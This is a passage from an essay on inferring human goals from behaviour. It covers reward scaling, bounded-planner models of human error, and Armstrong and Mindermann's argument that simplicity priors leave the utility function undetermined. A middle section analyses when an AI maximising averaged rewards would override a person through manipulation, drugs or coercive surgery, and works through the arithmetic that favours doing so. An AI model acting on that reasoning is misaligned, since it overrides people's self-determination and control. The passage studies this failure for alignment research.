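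Here $w(s,\pi)$ lists how often the policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The expected value of a policy is therefore $w(s,\pi)\cdot E[R]$, so the policy that is best for the average reward function also has the highest expected value.

The proof assumes that the numbers in different reward functions are comparable. Suppose the AI has a posterior of 0.9 that the commuter wants speed and 0.1 that she wants the view. The speed function gives the motorway 1 and the river road 0, and the view function gives the reverse, so the motorway averages 0.9 and the river road 0.1. Multiplying the view function by ten raises the river road's average to 1.0, and the AI sends her that way. Any factor above nine reverses the choice, even though the multiplication doesn't change how the view function ranks the roads or gambles between them.

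Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic, because rescaling a reward function does not change the order of preference. That holds for a single reward function, but when two are averaged, the order can depend on their relative scale. Adding a constant to one of them is safer, because it raises the average for every action equally, provided that the AI's choice of action is not evidence about what the person wants.

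Behaviour contains information about the scale of rewards only if the planner links scale to behaviour. Under noisy rationality, the probability of an action depends on the product of the reward and the reliability parameter $\eta$. Someone with rewards ten times larger and a tenth of the reliability makes the same choices. If an AI assumes equal reliability under both hypotheses, it can explain more consistent choices only by larger rewards. It then treats hesitation as evidence of low stakes, although people often hesitate most over decisions that matter greatly to them.

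Ramachandran and Amir's own bound on rewards has a related side effect. Their proof that the algorithm runs quickly needs $R_{\max}$ to shrink as the number of states grows. Shrinking the rewards while holding the reliability parameter fixed implies a more error-prone expert, and so changes the inference. They call the shrinking harmless because one can multiply the average reward by a constant afterwards. That rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't undo the effect on the inference.

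With a simplicity prior and no limit on the size of utilities, the average may not exist. A program for "the view function times $10^{10^n}$" is only slightly longer than a program for the view function, since it only has to specify $n$ as well. The program's prior weight falls roughly as $1/n^2$ while the utilities grow as $10^{10^n}$, so the sum diverges. If the planner ignores scale, observing more behaviour doesn't reduce these weights.

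### Ways to fix the scale

Limiting the range of utilities makes the average finite. Armstrong and Mindermann confine every reward to the interval from −1 to 1. But a limit alone doesn't make functions comparable, because one function's values may span the whole interval and another's only a tenth of it.

Designers can go further and rescale every function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. Ordinary choices then depend on extreme outcomes, however unlikely those are. Suppose that under the view hypothesis the commuter would value a house on the river at 100, the river road at 1 and the motorway at 0. Rescaling shrinks the gap between the roads to 0.01, so the view has almost no effect on the AI's decision about her drive, even if she could never afford the house.

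Dividing each function by its standard deviation across possible worlds reduces the influence of single extremes, but designers have to assign each world a probability to calculate it. It also amplifies narrow goals. A function that gives 1 to one world in a million and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so after division that world has a value of about 1,000, compared with 2 for each world favoured by a function that gives 1 to half of all worlds and 0 to the rest.

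Another option is to use a common unit by scaling every function to give the same value to, say, one extra hour of free time. Functions that barely value free time would then have to be scaled up enormously, and a function that is indifferent to it could not be scaled this way.

The AI could also avoid averaging and follow the most probable utility function. Rescaling the utility functions wouldn't change that choice, but the AI would ignore how much is at stake if a less probable one is correct. For example, it would take an action that has a posterior probability of 0.9 of being slightly convenient and 0.1 of being a catastrophe. A person's choices don't reveal which of these conventions is correct, because a convention compares rival hypotheses about the person, and at most one of them is true.

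### When the average favours overriding the person

Even with a fixed scale, an AI that maximises the average may have a reason to take over the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann start with the example of manipulative advertising, where a system pushes people into buying something and then concludes that they like it. More extreme methods include drugs and coercive brain surgery.

In the model, the AI makes a single choice at the start. It can leave the person alone to follow their own policy, or it can pick any reward function $R^a$ and override the person, who then follows $\pi^a$, the best policy for $R^a$. The person's ordinary reward function is $R$. A rival hypothesis is that the person has a "twisted" reward function, which equals $R$ if the AI leaves them alone and $R^a$ if it overrides them. A person with the twisted function would want whatever the AI makes them pursue.

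After the override, the person's behaviour fits either the twisted function with a planner that stays perfectly rational, or the ordinary function with a planner that has stopped responding to their goals. Behaviour therefore cannot exclude the twisted function, but any sensible prior gives it a very small probability $\epsilon$.

Suppose first that the person is perfectly rational when left alone. Leaving them alone is then worth $V^*_R$, the most that any policy can earn on $R$. Overriding them is better on average if

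$$\epsilon V^*_{R^a}+(1-\epsilon)V^{\pi^a}_R>V^*_R,$$

where $V^{\pi^a}_R$ is what the overridden person's behaviour earns on their ordinary reward function. Rearranging gives

$$\epsilon\,(V^*_{R^a}-V^*_R)>(1-\epsilon)(V^*_R-V^{\pi^a}_R).$$

The left side is the gain if the twisted hypothesis is true, and the right side is the loss if it is false, each weighted by its probability. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the person can score at most 60 on their ordinary goals, and an easy $R^a$ allows 100. The weighted gain is then 0.4, so overriding has the higher expected value if it lowers the score on the ordinary goals by less than about 0.404.

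Armstrong and Mindermann call it very plausible that the AI can find a suitable $R^a$. If $\epsilon$ is the same for every $R^a$, it always can, unless the person already earns the maximum possible reward under their own goals. The AI can pick a reward function that gives 1 whenever the person does what they would have done anyway. This doesn't change the person's behaviour, so the loss is zero, and the gain is positive because $R^a$ reaches its maximum. If the person is rational, no other override scores higher, so the AI would need a further reason to choose a harmful override, such as a prior that gives more weight to twisted functions with simple goals.

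The argument also depends on having only one twisted hypothesis. If the prior gives equal weight to a second hypothesis that rewards exactly the opposite of $R^a$, the two cancel and the gain disappears. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward dominates the decision. This cancellation resembles a standard reply to the wager.

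The result is much stronger for real people, because they are not perfectly rational. Suppose a person left alone earns only 45 of a possible 60. The AI can set $R^a$ equal to $R$ and make them pursue their own goals perfectly, for a gain of 15. This works even if $\epsilon$ is zero and the AI knows exactly what the person wants. Making the AI's choice of action independent of its beliefs about the person doesn't prevent this, because the gain comes from changing the person's behaviour, not the AI's beliefs.

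Overriding looks attractive partly because the model gives the AI no way to advise, teach or ask, and assumes that the override works perfectly and carries no penalty. More importantly, Armstrong and Mindermann extend $R$ to the overridden world by ignoring the override, so they assume that the person doesn't mind losing control. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where that person's policy leads to high regret, which even includes failing to make an irrational person rational.

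If being overridden has a disutility of 20 for the person, that outweighs the gain of 15. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show how much they would mind such an override, so the AI would have to infer the disutility from their other values. De Font-Reaulx's method finds objections to things that damage a person's other goals, but this override serves those goals better than the person does. The disutility therefore has to come from $r$, which means the person must value not being overridden for its own sake.

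## Bounded optimisation algorithms as models of people

A joint prior needs a definite set of planners. The bounded planner in the foot example gets easy questions right and guesses on hard ones, but its description doesn't specify which questions are hard. AI researchers and psychologists have proposed several planners with exact rules. Each rule predicts certain mistakes, and an AI that relies on a single rule will attribute any other mistake to what the person wants.

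### AIXI-tl

The commenter suggested AIXI-tl, a computable variant of an ideal agent called AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) defines AIXI as an agent that considers every computable environment, weights them with a simplicity prior, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out that calculation, so AIXI-tl searches only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and use at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and a rating, an estimate of the future reward from following that program.

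Before its first decision, AIXI-tl checks every string of a chosen length $l_P$ to see whether it is a proof that some program's rating never exceeds that program's true expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough. At each decision it runs all of them for up to $t$ steps, gives a rating of zero to any that has not finished, and takes the action chosen by the program with the highest rating. The proofs prevent a bad program from being selected because of an inflated rating. Hutter proves that AIXI-tl's ratings are at least as high as those of any single program that meets the length and time limits and has a short enough proof.

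AIXI-tl takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per decision, after a setup of about $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ programs. At a microsecond each, one decision would take some 40 million billion years. An AI therefore could not run AIXI-tl to find out what it would do under each candidate utility function.

Hutter sees a resemblance to human thinking, since people also estimate the consequences of several reactions in limited time and pick the best. But people don't prove their estimates, so they can behave differently from AIXI-tl. Suppose AIXI-tl's utility is linear in money, and it can either take £10 for certain or win £1,000 by saying correctly whether the $N$-th digit of pi is even, where $N$ is far too large for it to compute the digit within its limits. A person would guess, and expect £500 on average. But answering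 "even" is worth either £1,000 or nothing, and a program that can't work out the digit can't prove an estimate above zero, so AIXI-tl takes the £10.

AIXI-tl also fails to model ordinary slips, such as leaving home without the keys. A program that checks for keys is short and fast, so time and length limits tight enough to exclude it would also exclude any program that could drive to work.

### Noisy rationality

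Noisy rationality does not model computation. The rule is usually written $P(a)\propto\exp(\beta Q(a))$, where $\beta$ no longer denotes a discount factor but the reliability parameter that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call $\eta$.

Suppose the commuter cares only about speed, so $Q$ is −25 for the motorway and −35 for the river road, and $\beta$ is 0.2 per minute. She takes the motorway with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. If the motorway saved only one minute, the probability would be 0.55, and if it saved thirty, it would be 0.998. The rule therefore predicts that she errs at random, but less often when the error would lose her more time.

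The formula does have an interpretation in terms of limited resources. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which an agent trades expected utility against an information cost, such as the cost of departing from a default policy, and therefore chooses partly at random. If the default probabilities are $P_0(a)$ and the cost is $1/\beta$ times the relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), the best policy is

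$$P(a)\propto P_0(a)\exp(\beta Q(a)).$$

When the default treats all actions equally, the extended formula reduces to noisy rationality. When the default is a habit of taking the river road nine times in ten, the commuter's probability of taking the motorway drops from 0.88 to 0.45. The formula can represent a habit, but only if somebody supplies $P_0$. A commuter with no habit who thinks the view is worth eleven minutes of driving would also take the motorway with probability 0.45.

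Adding an option can make people more likely to choose one they already had, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) mention in *Resource-rational analysis*. For example, an overpriced third wine can make the second look reasonable. Plain noisy rationality cannot reproduce this effect. It gives every option some probability, and the probabilities must sum to one, so a new option lowers the probability of all the others.

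### Search of limited depth

Another planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and estimates the value of whatever it reaches. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the value of a state with $d$ steps of lookahead is

$$V_0(s)=h(s),\qquad V_d(s)=\max_a\,[\,r(s,a)+V_{d-1}(s')\,].$$

Here $h$ is a rough estimate used where the search stops.

This planner errs by missing consequences beyond its search depth. Suppose that capturing a pawn in chess gains one point but loses the queen, worth nine points, four moves later. A search three moves deep scores the capture at +1, and a search five moves deep scores it at −8. An AI that knows the player's depth can conclude that the player overlooked the loss and did not want it. The computation required grows rapidly with depth. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million sequences of six.

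In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call limits on lookahead in chess programs an engineering expedient. The limits are useful in practice, but there is little theory for choosing them. People also don't search evenly to a fixed depth. Lieder and Griffiths point out that people often plan backwards from a goal, which lets them ignore the vast majority of action sequences.

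Limited depth also fails to explain mistakes with immediate consequences. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus mention parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords. A single step of lookahead would have prevented this.

### The best program for a machine

A planner can be limited and still use its resources badly. Russell and Subramanian define a standard that excludes this. They start from perfect rationality, which selects the best possible rule $f$ from observations to actions:

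$$f^*=\arg\max_f V(f,E)$$

$V$ is the expected utility of following the rule in a set of environments $E$. No real machine meets this standard in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long, and it would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over the programs $L_M$ that a given machine $M$ can run:

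$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in L_M}V(m,M,E)$$

Russell and Subramanian call an agent that runs $m^*$ *bounded-optimal*. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, although they do not claim to know which.

They can identify the best program for simpler machines. One of their examples has three procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the machine must answer within six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, running only the slowest procedure has an expected quality of 0.21. Running all three from quickest to slowest, and using the best answer available when time runs out, raises the expected quality to 0.25.

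A machine that always ran the two-second procedure under a six-second deadline would be merely limited, not boundedly optimal, because the same hardware could score 0.5. Lieder and Griffiths apply this distinction to people. Infinitely many possible minds fit within human limits, and the boundedly optimal mind is the one that does best. AIXI-tl is hard to classify this way. It matches or beats the eligible programs within its limits by its own measure, but it needs about $2^l$ times their running time, so a machine with those limits could not run it.

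Bounded optimality is a strong assumption for the joint prior, because once the hardware and environments are fixed, each utility function implies one way of behaving, apart from ties. It rules out the perverse planner in the foot example without any evidence from behaviour, since reliably picking the worse of two easy options is never the best program. Bounded optimality also requires a program suited to the person's actual goals, but someone who changes career at fifty keeps habits that suited the old one.

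Memory is an example of what bounded optimality misses. People can memorise long lists by imagining the items along a familiar route, a technique called the method of loci. Davis and Marcus argue that such tricks show ordinary memory limits are not inevitable given the brain's architecture. If training alone improves performance that much, the brain could have run a better program before training than the one it was using.

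### Putting a price on thought

Lieder and Griffiths turn bounded optimality into a method for modelling people, which they call resource-rational analysis. They treat life as a series of episodes and score each heuristic (a mental shortcut) by the quality of its result minus the cost of the thinking involved:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\big(E[u(\text{result})]-E[\text{cost}(h)]\big)$$

$H$ is the set of heuristics the brain can execute, and the cost is the value of what the person could have done instead with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this equation for most decisions, so people do not solve it themselves. Because experience is also limited, a weaker version requires only the heuristic that is best given the available information about the environment.

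The method predicts that people will make errors when avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest, because it is good enough. People also tend to choose each of two uncertain rewards about as often as it pays out, although always choosing the more reliable one would earn more. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model that produces this pattern by basing each choice on a single mental simulation. A single simulation is optimal when carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it. More simulations are worthwhile when more money is at stake, and experiments have found that people choose the better option more often as payments rise.

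Further evidence suggests that people ration their thinking sensibly. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds that players' move times reflect both the benefits and the costs of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths report that human planning achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but people's planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. An AI that expected people to follow the optimal strategy at every step would need another explanation for the remaining 45 per cent.

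In another commentary on the article, Matteo Colombo objects that it is unclear when a departure from resource rationality counts as an error. An AI adviser needs a different notion of error anyway, because someone who stops thinking at the right moment is resource-rational but may still have the wrong answer. An AI that can compute with less effort can improve on that answer.

### A hard arithmetic question

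Suppose somebody offers a prize for saying correctly whether 8,633 is prime. It equals 89 × 97, so it is not prime, but finding this out may take 24 divisions, or four minutes at ten seconds each. If a person values a minute at £1 and has an even chance of being right without doing the divisions, then for a £2 prize, guessing gains £1 on average and doing the divisions loses £2. Doing the divisions is better than guessing only if the prize exceeds £8.

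A resource-rational planner weighs money against thinking time, so it guesses when £2 is at stake and calculates when £20 is. The AI can learn from this behaviour how much the person values money relative to thinking time, but not the absolute scale of either value.

AIXI-tl behaves differently because its limits do not depend on the prize. It either has enough steps for the divisions or does not, whether the prize is £2 or £20. Under limited lookahead, the question is not hard, because the prize is one step away from the answer. Counting every division as a step would make it hard, but a person with a lookahead depth of ten would then fail however large the prize. Noisy rationality predicts more correct answers for larger prizes but, as in the foot example, does not account for how hard the question is.

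### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they previously considered. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* notes that it occurs even when experimenters tell people to ignore the number, or show it too briefly for them to consciously perceive it.

Suppose donors give £35 on average after a letter that suggests £50, and £15 after an otherwise identical letter that suggests £10. The suggestion does not change what the money achieves, so it does not change $Q$. An AI that assumes noisy rationality would conclude that the people who received the first letter care more about the charity. Modelling the donors with AIXI-tl or limited lookahead doesn't fix this, because even a short program with a shallow search can ignore an irrelevant number.

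*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) derives the anchoring effect from a sampling algorithm. The algorithm starts at the anchor, proposes random adjustments, and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that favours more probable values. Stopping early leaves the estimate biased towards the anchor, but this bias disappears if the algorithm runs long enough. Stopping early can still be the best policy when time is valuable.

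In a simplified version, an anchor is 40 units too high, each adjustment halves the remaining error, each unit of error costs 10p, and each adjustment takes 40p worth of time. The first three adjustments save £2, £1 and 50p. A fourth would save only 25p, so the person stops with an error of 5 units. The error is in the same direction every time, which random noise cannot explain.

The evidence for this account is mixed. An experiment by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) supports the hypothesis that people adapt how many adjustments they make so as to trade off speed and accuracy nearly optimally. But *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard anchoring experiment. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less and showed more bias, as the account predicts. However,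 the paper itself found that the grogginess of waking at night does not magnify anchoring.

Raising the stakes is a more direct test. With stakes a hundred times higher, the simplified model makes nine adjustments instead of three, and the error falls from 5 units to less than 0.1. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested anchoring and three other biases in 1,236 college students in Nairobi, raising the stakes by the same factor, to more than a month's income. Response times rose by 40 per cent, but performance improved only slightly or not at all, and the high stakes did not come close to removing the bias in any task.

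A defender of the model could reply that the students had no better method available, so more thinking was of little use. That may be true, but then the effort of thinking explains little of the bias, and the AI needs information about which methods people have.

### A preference that reverses with time

Most weeks, the commuter sets her alarm on Sunday evening for six the next morning, so that she can start work early and leave at three. On Monday morning she switches it off and goes back to sleep.

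Suppose she really prefers the early start, and noisy rationality gives her a 0.88 probability of choosing it both when she plans and when she acts. The chance that she plans to get up and then stays in bed is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. The chance that she plans to sleep in and then gets up is the same. Random noise would therefore produce reversals equally often in both directions, but nearly all of hers go one way.

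Limited lookahead predicts reversals in the wrong direction. Suppose she looks 12 hours ahead. At eight on Sunday evening, her search includes the misery of getting up but not the early finish, so she does not set the alarm. At six on Monday, the early finish is nine hours away, so her search includes it and she gets up. A good estimate of what happens after those 12 hours would remove this mistake, but it would not make her set the alarm and then stay in bed, which is what she actually does.

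AIXI-tl can change its plans because it picks the highest-rated program afresh at each decision, but nothing in this process specifically favours staying in bed. Hutter warns that a newly chosen program may have to continue a strategy another one began, which he compares to taking over a different player's chess game.

Another possibility, suggested earlier, is that some inconsistent choices reflect the effort of working out what one's future self will want. The economist Xavier Gabaix has formalised this in a model where, as Lieder and Griffiths describe it, people pay attention to a few important variables and use default values for the rest. Suppose the commuter values leaving early at 5, and the unpleasantness of getting up at six is usually 3 but is 7 on a dark winter morning. On Sunday she uses the default of 3 and sets the alarm. Monday morning is dark, so she feels the full 7 and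 stays in bed. On this account her plan was the mistake, so an AI should let her sleep.

This explanation is plausible for the first dark Monday, but by the tenth, remembering the previous nine takes almost no effort, and she still sets the alarm. Lieder and Griffiths cite other resource-rational models that explain lapses of self-control by the mental effort of overriding an automatic response. Suppose getting up has a disutility of only 3 for her, but overriding the urge to stay in bed adds another 4. She stays in bed because the total of 7 exceeds the benefit of 5, but she would gain 2 if somebody else got her out of bed without that effort. If she put her alarm clock across the room, that would be some evidence for this explanation, because it suggests that she expects the urge and wants help overriding it.

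### Errors that no efficient algorithm would make

Resource rationality can explain some systematic mistakes that noisy rationality cannot, but human errors need not come from an efficient algorithm. Davis and Marcus point out that the theory requires people to trade effort against results optimally, although most people can remember times when their impatience had serious consequences they could have foreseen. Lieder and Griffiths explain some strange beliefs, such as the belief that the earth is flat, by arguing that they make little practical difference to the people who hold them. Davis and Marcus reply that this does not explain drunk driving, or the hundreds of people who have died while taking selfies.

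These cases matter for the joint model because an AI that considers only resource-rational planners has few ways to explain them. It can infer that a moment's thought would have taken extraordinary effort, or that the person thought a photograph was worth a serious risk of death. If it chooses the second explanation, it will be dangerously wrong about what the person wants.

Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality mainly as a research method, not as a claim that people are perfectly resource-rational, and they note that the processes that adapt people's heuristics are themselves limited. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the adaptation problem that resource rationality leaves to evolution is itself intractable. Evolution may still have found good solutions to many particular problems, but the proof weakens the case for assuming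 that it found the best ones.

Researchers can often preserve the claim that people are optimal within their cognitive limits by changing their assumptions about the brain. Under Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, they refine the assumed architecture when its predictions fail. That is reasonable in psychology, where further experiments can test the new assumption. But Davis and Marcus observe that, taken to the limit, the claim becomes meaningless, because the brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does.

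An AI that infers goals has the same freedom. Each adjustable feature of the architecture gives it another way to explain a choice without changing the utility function. It could explain the larger donations by generosity, or by a brain that needs a lot of effort to adjust away from £50. If it fixes the architecture in advance, it may misread errors that the architecture does not produce. To cover the parachutists, its prior must also give some probability to planners that are inefficient as well as limited, including ones that forget to pull a ripcord when remembering would have taken almost no effort.

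## Simplicity priors and why they leave the utility open

A prior that allows for flaws such as forgetfulness covers a vast number of planners, too many to assign probabilities by hand. A simplicity prior assigns them automatically by halving the weight of a planner and utility function pair for each extra bit needed to describe it. Contrived explanations of a person's behaviour therefore start with very low probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is not enough, because some of the shortest explanations of human behaviour are absurd.

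They assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, so only the prior can distinguish between the explanations that fit that policy.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early version of the argument, starts with an agent much simpler than a person. The agent presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and each further press of X makes it switch again. That is its entire program, but at least three accounts of what it wants are plausible. It may want to press button 0, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure, in which case the agent is rational throughout.

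One reader asked why we shouldn't conclude that the agent has no preferences, and compared it to a retractable pen, which stops writing when somebody presses its button. The reply was that many human values, especially ones people haven't examined much, also shift under influences that may or may not be relevant to them. This doesn't prove that the agent wants anything, but an observer who dismisses it for being so easily switched would have to dismiss a good part of human behaviour too.

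Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 shows more generally that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ for every input. For example, a planner that returns the commuter's actual driving regardless of what she wants is compatible with a love of speed, a love of the view and a wish to sit in traffic. The theorem also shows that a planner is compatible with $\pi$ if it returns $\pi$ for at least one reward function. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

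Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. Here the description is the policy, and the missing assumption is about the planner.

### What a wrong guess could cost

The *regret* of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward function:

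$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^\pi_R$$

Let $M$ be the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy $\pi$ an AI follows,

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}M.$$

To see why, take the policy $\pi'$ and the reward function $R$ for which regret reaches $M$, so that the best policy earns $M$ more than $\pi'$. Under $R$, $\pi$ must earn at least $M/2$ less than the best policy or at least $M/2$ more than $\pi'$. In the first case, its regret under $R$ is at least $M/2$. In the second case, reversing the sign of every reward makes $\pi$ earn at least $M/2$ less than $\pi'$, so its regret under $-R$ is at least $M/2$.

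Suppose an AI picks the commuter's road for one morning. Either the motorway is worth 1 to her and the river road −1, or the other way round. Picking the motorway has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

This result is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, named after results in optimisation which show that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in their version, because an unknown planner distorts behaviour in much the way that Everitt's unknown corruption distorts rewards. The bound is also a worst case. It treats the hypothesis that the commuter loves traffic jams the same as the hypothesis that she hates them, and any prior that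 makes the first improbable reduces the expected loss. Researchers usually get around such theorems by adopting a simplicity prior. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its argument that this does not work here.

### Twenty answers, counted in bits

An example shows why a simplicity prior does so little to determine the utility function. Someone answers twenty yes-or-no questions, all too hard for them to work out, and gets eleven right and nine wrong in no discernible pattern.

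Perhaps they wanted to be right every time and guessed. Each answer then had probability 1/2, so the likelihood of the record is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Or perhaps they had an exact planner, knew every answer, and had a utility function that favoured the right answer on eleven particular questions and the wrong one on the other nine. The record is then certain, so its likelihood is 1. But this utility function has to contain a patternless list of twenty yes-or-no entries, which takes 20 bits to write down.

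Let $k_g$ be the number of bits needed to describe the guesser, and $k_e$ the number needed for the exact planner and its utility function without the list. The posterior odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{guesser}\mid D)}{P(\text{exact}\mid D)}=\frac{2^{-k_g}\cdot 2^{-20}}{2^{-(k_e+20)}\cdot 1}=2^{\,k_e-k_g}.$$

The twenties cancel. Two hundred answers would cancel in the same way, so the odds stay where they were before the first question.

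A third explanation puts the list in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, so in their setting the planner has to contain each guess as a fixed answer. This again takes 20 bits and gives the record a likelihood of 1. The information in the answers takes the same number of bits whether it appears in the likelihood, the planner or the utility function.

A simplicity prior does help when the answers follow a pattern. If the person had got all twenty answers right, an exact planner that simply wanted to be right could be described without a list, and the record would favour it over guessing by about a million to one. The prior can distinguish knowledge from luck, but it cannot determine whether wrong answers came from bad luck or a strange desire to be wrong.

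Asking the same questions again may not help the observer distinguish a guesser from an exact planner. A guesser might change some answers, which a fixed list of desires would not predict, but a utility function can also depend on the date. A second round of patternless answers therefore lowers the guesser's log-likelihood by another 20 bits and adds another 20 bits to the exact planner's list.

The explanations also agree about a twenty-first question. The guesser is equally likely to be right or wrong, and continuing the exact planner's list with "right" or "wrong" takes one bit either way. An AI that only forecasts the answer can use either explanation, but one meant to help the person needs to choose between them. If the person was guessing, it should supply the right answer every time, but if the person has the exact planner, it should deliberately give nine wrong answers when the original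 questions come up again.

### Three degenerate pairs

The exact planner with its list is somewhat like a *degenerate pair*, one of the worst explanations of a whole human life. A degenerate pair fits a person's behaviour perfectly but puts all the information in the planner or all of it in the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs from any policy $\pi$.

The pair $(p_\pi,0)$ combines a reward of zero everywhere with an *indifferent* planner, which returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Under this pair, the commuter drives to work but has no preferences about any outcome.

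The pair $(p_g,R_\pi)$ uses a *greedy* planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward:

$$p_g(R)(s)=\arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action that the person's policy selects in each state and 0 to every other action. Under this reward function, the commuter wants everything she does, including mistakes such as leaving her coffee on the roof of the car.

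The pair $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ negates both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, so the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under this pair, the commuter always chooses the action she most dislikes.

Each pair reproduces the policy exactly. For example, $-p_g(-R_\pi)=p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$, because the two minus signs cancel. But an AI that acted on the reward from each pair would behave very differently. With a reward of zero, it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. With $R_\pi$, it would keep the commuter's life exactly as it is, including her mistakes. With $-R_\pi$, it would try to stop her doing anything she would otherwise have done.

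### How simple the degenerate pairs are

Armstrong and Mindermann show that such pairs take very few more bits to describe than sensible ones, so a simplicity prior does not penalise them heavily. Given any compatible pair, sensible or not, a program can obtain the policy by running the pair's planner on its reward function. To turn the policy into $(p_\pi,0)$, the program adds an instruction to ignore the input and a reward of zero. To turn it into $(p_g,R_\pi)$, the program adds a rule that checks whether an action matches the policy and a short loop that finds the largest of several numbers. Reversing both signs then gives $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$.

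Let $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ be the conversions to the three degenerate pairs, and let $F_4$ simply reverse both signs of a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language $L$ *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions ever adds more than $c$ bits to the shortest description:

$$K_L(F_i(p,R))-K_L(p,R)\le c$$

Proposition 7 follows because converting the simplest pair compatible with a person's policy into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most $c$ bits. All three are therefore within $c$ bits of the minimum.

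The proof is sound if the language is c-reasonable for a small $c$. Armstrong and Mindermann support this premise by observing that the conversions take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages. They do not calculate $c$, and describe a reasonable language as one whose $c$ "we feel is intuitively low enough".

Even if the degenerate pairs are simple, the size of $c$ matters. If $c$ is 100, a degenerate pair could be 100 bits longer than the simplest pair, and a simplicity prior would then favour the simplest pair by $2^{100}$ to one. If the simplest pair were also the sensible one, the prior would work very well. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann had a related worry and asked for an upper bound on the constant, because in that draft the degenerate pairs were only among a set of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with it. Proposition 7 is therefore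 a problem for a simplicity prior only if the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one, which needs a separate argument.

### Opposite goals

Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair. If $(p,R)$ is compatible with a person's policy, so is $(-p,-R)$, and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits. The bound holds in both directions because reversing the signs twice restores the original pair.

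This can happen with ordinary behaviour. A traffic engineer might describe the commuter with a program that stores the minutes each road takes and searches for the smallest number. If we read those minutes as rewards, the program describes her, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, as having an anti-rational planner and wanting long drives. It still predicts her driving perfectly, but an AI that took the minutes as her goals and maximised them would send her by the slowest road.

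If the AI averages reward functions over the posterior, a one-bit difference in description length can reverse its behaviour. If $R$ and $-R$ have equal posterior weight, they cancel, and the AI is left with a reward of zero everywhere. If the pair with $-R$ is one bit longer, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the average is $R/3$, which ranks every plan as $R$ does. If the pair with $R$ is one bit longer, the average is $-R/3$, and the AI does the opposite of what the person wants. Which pair is longer may depend on whether the designers of the language preferred to write rewards or costs.

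The foot example also depended on such a ratio. Its prior favoured the bounded planner over the perverse one by 50 to 1, or about 5.6 bits. A simplicity prior would reproduce that ratio only if the language happened to make the perverse planner about six bits longer.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

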